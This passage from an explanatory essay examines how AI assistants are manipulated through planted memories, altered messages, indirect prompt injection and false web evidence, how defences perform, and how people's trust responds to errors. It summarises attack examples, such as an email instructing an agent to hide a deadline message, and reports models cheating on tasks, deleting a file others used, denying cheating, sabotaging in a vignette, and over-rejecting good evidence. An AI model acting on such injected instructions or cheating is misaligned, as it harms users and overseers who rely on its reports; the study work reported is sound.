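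Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal gang, and some of these businesses may regard the practice as ordinary marketing. People usually recognise an advertisement and can discount it, but a user who clicks the button in March and asks about investments in May is unlikely to connect the two. The planted memory can also have effects the company didn't intend. Microsoft points out that an assistant that treats a website as an authority may also trust comments strangers have left there.

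Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people got biased answers. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its Copilot.

### Altered messages

An attacker can also change a user's message on its way to the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They wrote 12 conversations in which an imaginary patient asked for treatment, and ran each one on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times with an attack and three times without. In the attacked conversations, software added instructions to one of the patient's messages before the model received it. Some additions contained invented studies or guidelines.

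The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of those without an attack. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the recommendation was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

The three models were small and inexpensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version of the attack on the leading models of October 2025. The patient was pregnant and had nausea, and the attack promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five of their trials, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five trials of one scenario can't give a precise rate, since a model that recommended the drug only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing so all five times. But even the lowest plausible rate would be unacceptable for a drug that a pregnant woman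 should never take for nausea.

The study is more useful as a measure of how easily false evidence misleads models once it reaches them. The 94.4% is not a patient's chance of getting manipulated advice, because the attacker first has to control something between the patient and the model, such as a malicious browser extension. An extension that can rewrite her question may also be able to rewrite the answer on her screen, and a better model would not protect her from that.

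### Why partial attacks escape notice

Benchmarks are designed to measure overall ability, which a partial attack barely changes. Suppose a model gets 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right. Its score is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If an attack makes five of the correct answers wrong, the score falls by half a point, which is small enough to be chance. Including the poisoned topic in the benchmark therefore isn't enough to reveal the attack.

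An attack is even harder to detect when it depends on a trigger. A tester who asked a thousand questions about ibuprofen and warfarin would miss the attack if none of them named the brand that triggers it, and Souly and colleagues' results with similar phrases suggest that a similar name would not expose it either.

Users are less likely than testers to notice an attack, because most of what they see is correct. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which attackers generally had to make an AI agent do something harmful and keep it out of the agent's final message to the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker's email contained instructions to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The rest of the summary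 could be accurate, so the user would have no reason to search for the missing email.

The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and a real attacker usually can't. But participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end, so they had not run out of weaknesses.

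Corrupted answers are not always convincing. In Chen and colleagues' study, a separate model that saw only the question and the answer rated the credibility of answers from successful attacks at 0.39 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.79 for answers from failed attacks. An enthusiastic recommendation of an unknown brand can look odd to a reader who hasn't seen the invented reviews. But models were poor judges of their own answers. When attacks involving consumer technology succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while the separate model rated the same answers 0.30.

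Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check. Microsoft advises users to ask for an explanation and references when a recommendation looks suspicious. This might expose a planted memory, but a model can also write a persuasive explanation for a false answer, and users following this advice will only ask if something already looks wrong to them.

### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to attack a model during training and reward it for continuing its original task. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded in an automated exercise that they had kept out of its training. The model also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. On the hardest attacks, which involved settings or strengths that it had not met in training, its rate of resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.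 Scoring errors may explain some of the failures, but Wallace and colleagues accept that robustness "remains far from solved".

A low failure rate is less reassuring when attackers can try more than once. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July results from a common test. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 100,000 assistants read a planted page and each reading counted as a separate attempt, a failure rate of 0.2% would still mean about 200 compromised answers.

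Defenses have improved quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without extra safeguards. With the safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Less than six months later, The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. By the rule used earlier for the lawyer's citations, zero failures in 129 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming real attackers use the same methods as the testers. OpenAI said in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem.

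Many people also use weaker models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across several companies' models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than most, at 8.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from doing its job would have had considerable success.

### False evidence without any instructions

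Most of these scores measure whether a model obeys planted instructions. The most successful attacks in Chen and colleagues' study contained false evidence and no instructions, so a model could get a perfect score on a prompt injection test and still repeat a false claim from an invented clinic's website.

Warnings help a little. Chen and colleagues told three of the models to examine their sources, compare them and look for signs of manipulation. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Using the standard set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, made two models safer but Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable, raising the success rate of pages from invented institutions by 31.8 percentage points. A company therefore needs to test the model and the software around it together.

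The two models that resisted best seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some of the results looked coordinated, and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini, which attackers fooled only 0.8% of the time, ran few searches and apparently relied on what it already knew. That works well for a question about warfarin and ibuprofen, but poorly for one about a drug that its maker recalled last week.

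A model can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw. With genuine search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. With planted results, GPT-5.4 mini accepted an invented add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. A model that rejects good evidence as well as bad does not give its user a sound answer, though here a refusal is much less dangerous than installing unknown software.

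### Checking the answer instead

Another defence is to check the model's answers, regardless of how the falsehood got in. Oermann's team compared models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, though the method's usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct answers. It is well suited to catching the false claim about warfarin, because such a database contains drug interactions. It would help less with a missing warning, which leaves no false statement to look up, or with a fund recommendation that is accurate but biased.

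HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a suggestion from two Cambridge psychologists, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, for a kind of inoculation during training. Developers would train a model on false health claims while explicitly instructing it to produce misinformation. They hope the model would learn to associate such claims with that instruction, and so be more truthful when asked to be helpful. This is a proposal for medical models, and its effect has not been measured.

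Planted memories are easier to deal with once someone looks for them. Many assistants let users view and delete stored memories. Microsoft also filters known attacks and separates users' instructions from outside content. But an entry calling a company a trusted source may look like something the user once said.

Lee and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that American and European rules did not require developers of medical models to test them against attackers, and urged regulators to require it. That would be sensible, but passing once would not be enough. Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks have easily beaten defences that had scored perfectly in earlier tests, and they plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios every quarter.

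## Does one manipulated answer give reason to doubt the others?

Suppose the woman who takes warfarin learns that the chatbot's reassurance about one brand of ibuprofen came from a page the seller had doctored. She should ignore that answer. But the chatbot has also told her which foods to avoid and what her last blood test meant, and she now has to decide whether to still believe any of that.

The argument for doubting everything has four steps:

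1. Someone manipulated one of the system's answers.
2. Users can't tell manipulated answers from sound ones.
3. So any answer is more likely to be manipulated than users had thought.
4. So users must check every answer, and the system loses much of its value.

In *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) expected most data poisoning to have little effect on the public's trust, but thought that a high-profile attack, for example on a model that diagnoses illness, could make people lose trust in machine learning more broadly. They offered no measurements, and experiments on how people react would not show whether the reaction is reasonable.

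### The argument in numbers

Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that an attacker has compromised her chatbot, and that the attacker would then alter 5% of its answers. The chance that any given answer is altered is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. If she discovers an altered answer, she knows that the chatbot is compromised, so the chance for each of the other answers rises a hundredfold, to 5%. Even so, 95% of them are still unaltered.

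She skipped a check if the chance of a false citation was below 0.2%, because a check costs $20 and a false citation costs $10,000. Before the discovery, manipulation cost her an average of $5 per unchecked answer, so checking for it wasn't worthwhile. Now it costs her an average of $500, so checking is worthwhile.

The hundredfold rise comes entirely from the 1% she started with, and it matters less than the 5%. If the attacker had altered only one answer in 10,000, the discovery would still have raised the chance a hundredfold, from 0.0001% to 0.01%. But 0.01% is a twentieth of her threshold, so she could have carried on as before.

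A user who learns of one altered answer won't know how many others the attacker altered, but how it was found gives some evidence. Suppose she found it while checking 20 answers at random. If the attacker alters 5% of answers, she had a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker alters one in 10,000, she had a 0.2% chance. Her discovery is therefore strong evidence for the higher rate over the lower one. It would be much weaker evidence if a security researcher had searched through a million answers to find one.

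She also needs to know that the answer was manipulated and not just wrong. If the chatbot hallucinates in 1% of its answers, finding one wrong answer raises the chance that it is compromised from 1% to only about 6%, because ordinary errors are much more common than altered answers. Finding the doctored page behind the answer would be far better evidence.

But if the chatbot hallucinates 1% of the time, the lawyer should already have been checking every citation, so discovering the attack gives her no extra work. Doubting the other answers because one was manipulated only changes what people should do if the system was previously reliable enough to use unchecked. The legal research tools that researchers have tested made far too many errors for that. As models improve, more systems will become reliable enough to use unchecked, and discovering an attack will create more work for their users.

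How much value the system loses depends on how hard it is to check an answer compared with getting it some other way. In the earlier example, a paralegal charged $50 to find a case. If the lawyer has to check every citation whoever finds it, the chatbot still saves her the $50. But the patient's best check is to ask a pharmacist, who could have answered the question in the first place, so once she has to check everything, the chatbot saves her almost nothing.

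### When the doubt can stay narrow

The lawyer may have some reason to think that the attack doesn't affect a particular answer. To use that answer unchecked, she has to be more than 96% sure of this, since a 4% chance that the attack affects it, multiplied by 5%, is 0.2%.

The most natural reason to keep trusting another answer is that it is about a different subject. A company that sells ibuprofen has no motive to alter answers about contract law, and Souly and colleagues found that a planted trigger can be very precise. If the patient knows that the doctored page concerned one brand, she can reasonably worry less about what the chatbot says about leafy vegetables. However, others may be able to exploit the same weakness as this seller, and she knows only about the seller who got caught. If she is 90% sure that nobody has tampered with the answers on other subjects, the remaining 10% still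 leaves each of them with a 0.5% chance of being altered, which is too high by the lawyer's standard.

A repair is another possible reason to trust the other answers, depending on what was fixed. In January 2025, the security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker's hidden instructions steal a user's private data, and Microsoft fixed it. Willison, who writes a weblog about software, described the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. The flaw exposed data and didn't corrupt answers, but it shows why a user should ask exactly what the developer repaired. Deleting a doctored page ends one attack, while changing how the chatbot chooses its sources might also prevent the next. Neither corrects the answers that people received before the repair and may still be acting on.

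Users might also learn to recognise altered answers. This is difficult when the attacker is trying to hide, as contestants generally had to in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Even a fairly good warning sign may not be enough. Suppose that 90% of altered answers recommend a brand by name, but only 10% of sound ones do. After the discovery, about 32% of the answers that name a brand are altered, and the lawyer should check those. But about 0.6% of the others are altered too, which is three times her threshold. The sign would have to appear in about 97% of altered answers before she could stop checking the rest, and an attacker who knew about it could stop naming the brand.

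### When the attacker picks the costliest cases

So far, the altered answers could have been anywhere. An attacker can do much more damage by choosing them.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about money with 99% accuracy, so ten answers are wrong. For 990 of the questions, such as which budgeting app is easiest to use, a wrong answer costs the user $10. The other ten are about where to put a lifetime's savings, and a wrong answer costs $50,000. If the ten errors are random, users can expect to lose about $5,100 in total. If an attacker makes exactly the ten savings answers wrong, users lose $500,000.

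In general,

expected loss per answer = average error rate × average loss + covariance of the two.

The covariance measures whether errors are more common where losses are larger. It is zero if errors are equally common at all stakes. In the example, the first part is $5.10 and the covariance is $494.90, so nearly all of the loss comes from errors being concentrated in high-stakes decisions. An accuracy score doesn't measure this concentration.

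An attacker's profit doesn't always depend on the user's loss, though. Someone promoting an expensive fund gains more when a customer invests more, so the most profitable answers to alter are also the most costly for users. But a company selling ibuprofen earns the same from a packet whether or not the buyer has a bleed. It will mostly alter the answers that increase sales, which may not be the ones where false advice is most dangerous.

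This gives users a reason to start checking the answers with the highest stakes. If a $20 check catches every error, then before the discovery it was worthwhile for the lawyer only when a mistake would cost more than $40,000 ($20 / 0.05%). Afterwards, it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $400 ($20 / 5%). Users therefore don't need to check every answer, even from a system known to be compromised. Someone who asks for a film recommendation can still ignore the problem, and someone who checks everything above $400 can't lose more than that on any single altered answer.

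### From one system to another

The lawyer could switch to a different chatbot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it shares the flaw and that, if it does, the attacker would alter the same 5% of its answers. The chance that any given answer is altered is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. That is five times her threshold, so she would have to check the second chatbot's answers too, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

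Whether 20% is reasonable depends on the flaw. Two chatbots that search the same web can read the same doctored page, and two models trained on the same poisoned text may have learned the same falsehood. But a false memory planted in one assistant will not appear in another.

Models also tend to share weaknesses. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on other companies' models. A single attack succeeded 58% of the time on one of Google's Gemini models, and 50% and 45% of the time on two others. These figures measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, so a second chatbot would give altered answers only if an attacker had reached it too.

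Misbehaviour can spread between AI systems that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of agents still cheated. No outsider was manipulating these agents, but a firm that has one agent draft a document and another review it shouldn't assume that their failures are independent.

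### When distrust of every model goes too far

Headlines that seem to justify distrusting all models are easy to find. Every model in the 2025 competition failed at least once in every category of attack. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

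But the fact that every model failed at least once shows very little about how often any of them fails. The competition's 1.8 million attacks average about 82,000 per model, so a model that resisted 99.9% of them would still have failed about 80 times.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the two highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

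The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Its results are also imprecise because the test has only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This interval is too wide to rank the best few models reliably, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be explained by this imprecision.

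On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These percentages differ from the other test's, but Grok cheated much more often than Opus on both, so evidence that Grok cheated reveals fairly little about Opus.

Low rates of cheating still matter for agents that work all day. Gray Swan's researchers point out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents get many opportunities to cheat. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 separate opportunities.

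Cheating is probably better evidence about a model's other behaviour than a successful attack is. A model that cheats learned to do so in training and continues to do so on new tasks. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways. A doctored web page is outside the model, so when the model repeats it, a user mainly learns that outsiders can tamper with what the model reads.

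The tracker's figures for prompt injection are therefore more relevant to the lawyer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google made both the model that did worst on cheating and the one that best resisted injection, so the company behind a model is a poor guide to how it will do on either measure.

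Suppose the lawyer hears that hidden instructions have compromised a chatbot built on Nemotron, while hers is built on Argon. If she takes 2.3% as the chance that the same attack worked on hers, the chance that any given answer is altered is 2.3% × 5%, or about 0.1%. That is below her threshold, so the news gives her no reason to start checking. If the news is about Argon and her chatbot uses Nemotron, the same calculation gives 4.7%, and she should check everything important. She has much more reason to worry about a failure in a system stronger than her own than about a failure in a weaker one.

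These figures are only a rough guide. An attack that has already fooled one model is likely to be better than average, so 2.3% may be too low. The test also covers only hidden instructions, not false evidence.

### Lemons and liars

The lawyer can do this calculation only if she knows which model she is using. People often don't know which model runs a hospital's or bank's chatbot, so they have to treat it as an average model.

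*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this kind of ignorance can keep good products from selling. Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a good used car and $4,000 for a bad one, a "lemon", but can't tell them apart. If half the cars are good, buyers will offer about $7,000. An owner who thinks a good car is worth $8,000 won't accept that offer. Soon only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $4,000, and nobody can sell a good car, even though buyers would pay $10,000 for one they knew was good.

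Something similar could happen among AI developers. If hospitals can't tell which models resist manipulation, they won't pay more for one that does, and a developer that spends heavily on defences will struggle to recover the cost. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to keep good products on the market. A public tracker could help similarly, as long as buyers use it and tell their own customers which model they chose.

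The used-car comparison doesn't work for the answers of a single chatbot. An owner can withdraw a good car from sale when the price is too low, but a chatbot's sound answers stay sound however little people trust them. A used-car seller also knows whether the car is a lemon, while a chatbot's developer may know no more than its users about which answers an attacker has altered.

Some people can also benefit from general doubt. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, an article about realistic forged video and audio, coined the term "liar's dividend" for how such forgeries help liars escape accountability for things that are true. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, explains that teaching the public about forgeries can make this worse, because people who know that recordings can be fake are more likely to doubt real ones. Crothers and colleagues describe a related habit on social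 media, where users dismiss real people they disagree with as "bots".

Unlike the argument about the lawyer's citations, the liar's dividend requires someone to exploit the doubt. Suppose a chatbot correctly warns that a fund's charges are unusually high. After a well-publicised attack, the fund's manager can say that a competitor must have tampered with the answer. A developer could likewise blame an attacker for its own error. A real attack makes such claims more believable, but still not likely. If an attacker has altered 5% of the answers, 19 out of 20 are still genuine, and the people who most want to call an answer fake are often those who would be embarrassed if it were true.

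## What happens to people's trust after an error they notice or miss?

Few people would do the lawyer's arithmetic after finding a bad answer. Psychologists have measured how people actually react, first with simple forecasting programs and more recently with language models. Most of their experiments involve accidental errors rather than attacks, and most measure questionnaire ratings rather than decisions with something at stake.

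### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it. If her satnav had made the same mistake, she might hesitate to use it again. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses an example like this to introduce a pattern, which it tests in five experiments of 206 to 1,036 participants each.

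In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They had to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the students' true results. A second group made 15 predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

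The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Pride in their own judgement can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened when the human forecaster was a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion* and attribute it to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

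Other researchers found the opposite preference, called *algorithm appreciation*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, on tasks ranging from visual estimates to geopolitical forecasts. Han and Ko (2025), who describe this study in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, also found algorithm appreciation in an experiment in which 189 people compared human and algorithmic financial advisers.

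Han and Ko reconcile the two findings by suggesting that people start with high expectations of algorithms and keep them until they see an error. Task type probably matters as well as timing, since appreciation is stronger for numerical tasks than for subjective ones. But if timing explains most of the difference, aversion depends on noticing an error.

Aversion also depends on how bad the errors look. In experiments described in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been, and their aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. The original result may therefore apply less well to chatbots. Predictions of student performance are nearly always off by some amount, so anyone who watched 15 of them saw many errors, while someone who asks a good chatbot 15 questions may see none.

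People are more forgiving when they have some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Chatbot users can usually edit an answer or ask for another, which may weaken their aversion. This control won't necessarily improve their decisions, because someone who knows less than the model will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

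*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, cites research in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a person after getting bad advice, unless the algorithm could learn. A user who corrects a chatbot may assume it has learned from the correction. Usually the correction affects only that conversation and doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user can get the same wrong answer.

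### How trust falls and recovers

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, researchers showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer contained an error. Participants rated their trust in the model and the reliability of its answers. To help trust recover, the researchers gave each participant either a score for the model's confidence, an explanation of what the model could do, or a chance to give feedback.

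Trust fell immediately after an error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of correct answers restores about the same amount of trust, so going from one correct answer to two helps about as much as going from eight to sixteen.

The recovery was the same whichever kind of help participants got. Everyone got some help, so the study can't show whether any of it worked, and the 17 answers after the error may have restored trust by themselves. With only about 23 people in each group, the researchers would probably have missed anything but a large difference between groups. Trust may also have recovered less fully than the ratings suggest, because participants expressed lasting distrust in their comments even though the later answers were accurate.

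Han and Ko cite research in which errors on simple tasks reduced trust more than errors on difficult ones. That is sensible if a system that fails at easy questions must be worse at hard ones, but this isn't always true of language models. A chatbot might lose more trust by getting a capital city wrong than by missing an obscure drug interaction that could put someone in hospital.

An explanation might help more if it addresses the error itself. In Han and Ko's second experiment, 294 people used an algorithmic financial adviser over three rounds. The researchers varied whether its advice was accurate and whether an explanation followed an error. A single error reduced trust sharply. The accuracy of the advice accounted for 14% of the variation in trust, which is usually considered a large effect. Explanations helped trust recover, with some evidence that it rose above its level before the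 error.

That last result may not be good news. Suppose the adviser explains that it used last year's interest rate by mistake. The customer can then look out for the same error. Han and Ko emphasise this benefit, arguing that a good explanation clarifies the system's limits and guides what the user does next. But the explanation alone doesn't make the next recommendation more accurate, and the customer has just learned that the adviser can be wrong, so it is hard to see why she should trust it more than she did at the start.

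People who knew more about finance lost more trust after an error and regained more after an explanation. The larger loss makes sense, because they could better see how bad the advice was. They may have regained more because they understood the explanation better, or only because they had lost more.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied how the timing and severity of an error affect trust. Their 364 participants worked with a simulated image classifier, not a language model. Some imagined being military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined being social media moderators protecting children. Each participant saw the classifier label 14 images. In most groups, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. A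 separate group of 117 people had rated the severity of these mistakes.

After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Timing and severity made a statistically significant difference only among participants who imagined being military operators. Those who imagined being moderators may have felt that less was at stake.

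It is reasonable to lose more trust over a severe mistake, because it does more harm. Losing more trust over a mistake just because it came last is harder to justify, since one error in 14 is the same evidence about accuracy wherever it falls, unless the system has changed in the meantime. An update or an attack can change a chatbot overnight, so its users have some reason to give recent errors more weight.

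The timing result may also reflect the gradual recovery seen in the trivia study. Participants who saw the mistake first went on to see 13 correct labels before giving their rating, while those who saw it last had no chance to regain trust. Either way, someone who controls the order of the answers can influence people's trust in them. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could do this deliberately by ending a session on a success.

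Experiments with a planned error are weak evidence about everyday use, where people may go months without noticing an error. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 chatbot users online about how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of these, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

Only 68% said they had ever experienced a hallucination, and some had little trust to lose because they had been sceptical from the start, so the 49% doesn't show that half of users forgive errors. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because some of these people seem to have lost their trust when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

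What people say about their trust may not match what they do. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study became suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before, while another went back to Google. Some said they always checked a chatbot's output, yet admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. The researchers had no chat logs with which to check whether people had changed their habits.

### When one system's failure damages trust in others

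*Spillover of distrust* is a loss of trust in systems or answers other than the one that failed. Longoni and colleagues studied it in 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly using stories about errors in welfare programmes. In one experiment, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and half read that a person had.

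Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar stories produced similar gaps in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues argue that this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. A reader who hears about a careless official in Arkansas can easily imagine a careful one in Kentucky, but may assume that Kentucky's algorithm works much like Arkansas's. On average, participants rated the similarity of such algorithms to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants' knowledge of AI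 made no difference, though those uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

The researchers then tried to change this perception. They told some participants that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. These participants rated another algorithm's likelihood of error at 4.64 and another person's at 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. Without this information, the ratings were 5.28 and 4.39. Human oversight also lowered the rating, from 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone to 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

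Either message could reassure people who ought to stay worried. Longoni and colleagues point out that government systems do come from many different suppliers. But language models have many errors in common, and a chatbot company could stress how different its model is even when the model shares the weakness that an attacker has just exploited in a competitor's. Stressing human oversight could also mislead, because people often approve automated recommendations that are wrong.

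Distrust seems to spread further between algorithms than between companies. In another of the experiments, participants who read about an algorithm's failure rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14, while those who read about a company's failure rated another company's chance at 4.21. If this holds for chatbots, a scandal about one company's chatbot may hurt its competitors more when people blame the technology than when they blame the company.

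The stories, which researchers call vignettes, are good for isolating one factor because the two versions differ by only a few words. They are much worse at showing what people would do when refusing to use a system would mean losing something. Participants who read about a faulty algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used one. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who read about a person. Both averages are on the likely side, and someone who needed 56 hours of care a week would probably apply whether a person or an algorithm did the calculations.

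Everyone in these experiments also read about a failure, so the results compare reactions to an algorithm's failure with reactions to a person's, but don't show how much either failure lowered trust.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used two versions of a story about an office assistant. In one, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on the company's equipment so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts its colleagues' work and gets many of them into trouble. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

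In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant's wrongdoing affected people's views of its whole group, whether it was a chatbot or a person. Chatbot assistants in general scored 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the sabotage, while human assistants in general scored 2.67 and 3.49. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. AIs in general scored 2.51 after the harmless story about an AI and 3.61 after the sabotage. Humans in general scored 4.05 and 4.15, so one person's wrongdoing made almost no difference.

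Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. Experience may also explain part of it. An adult has met thousands of people and learns very little about humanity from one more dishonest office worker, but may know only a few AI systems. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less likely than humans to behave immorally.

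These are moral judgements, which are different from trust. Someone could think an AI capable of sabotage and still rely on it to add up numbers, or think it harmless but not rely on it because they find it useless.

### Mistakes and manipulation

The experiments so far involve ordinary mistakes, except for Manoli and colleagues' story, in which the assistant behaves badly. No participants were told that an outsider had tampered with an answer, so the experiments are indirect evidence of how people would react to an attack.

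How to repair trust after a failure could depend heavily on its cause. Han and Ko draw on research about trust between people, in which an explanation can help after a failure of competence but a failure of integrity needs a different approach. They treat algorithms' errors as failures of competence. If a chatbot recommends an expensive fund because it miscalculated the charges, explaining the miscalculation may satisfy the customer. She might react differently if the chatbot recommended the fund because its seller had planted a false review. She could blame the chatbot for believing the review, the company for ignoring a known weakness, or only the seller.

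Researchers could test whether the cause of an error affects trust by giving everyone the same wrong answer, then telling some participants that it was an ordinary mistake and others that somebody had planted it. Participants would then decide whether to stake their own money on the chatbot's next answer. Dietvorst and colleagues used bonus payments in a similar way. A choice that risks money is better evidence of reliance than a rating.

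### Errors that people miss

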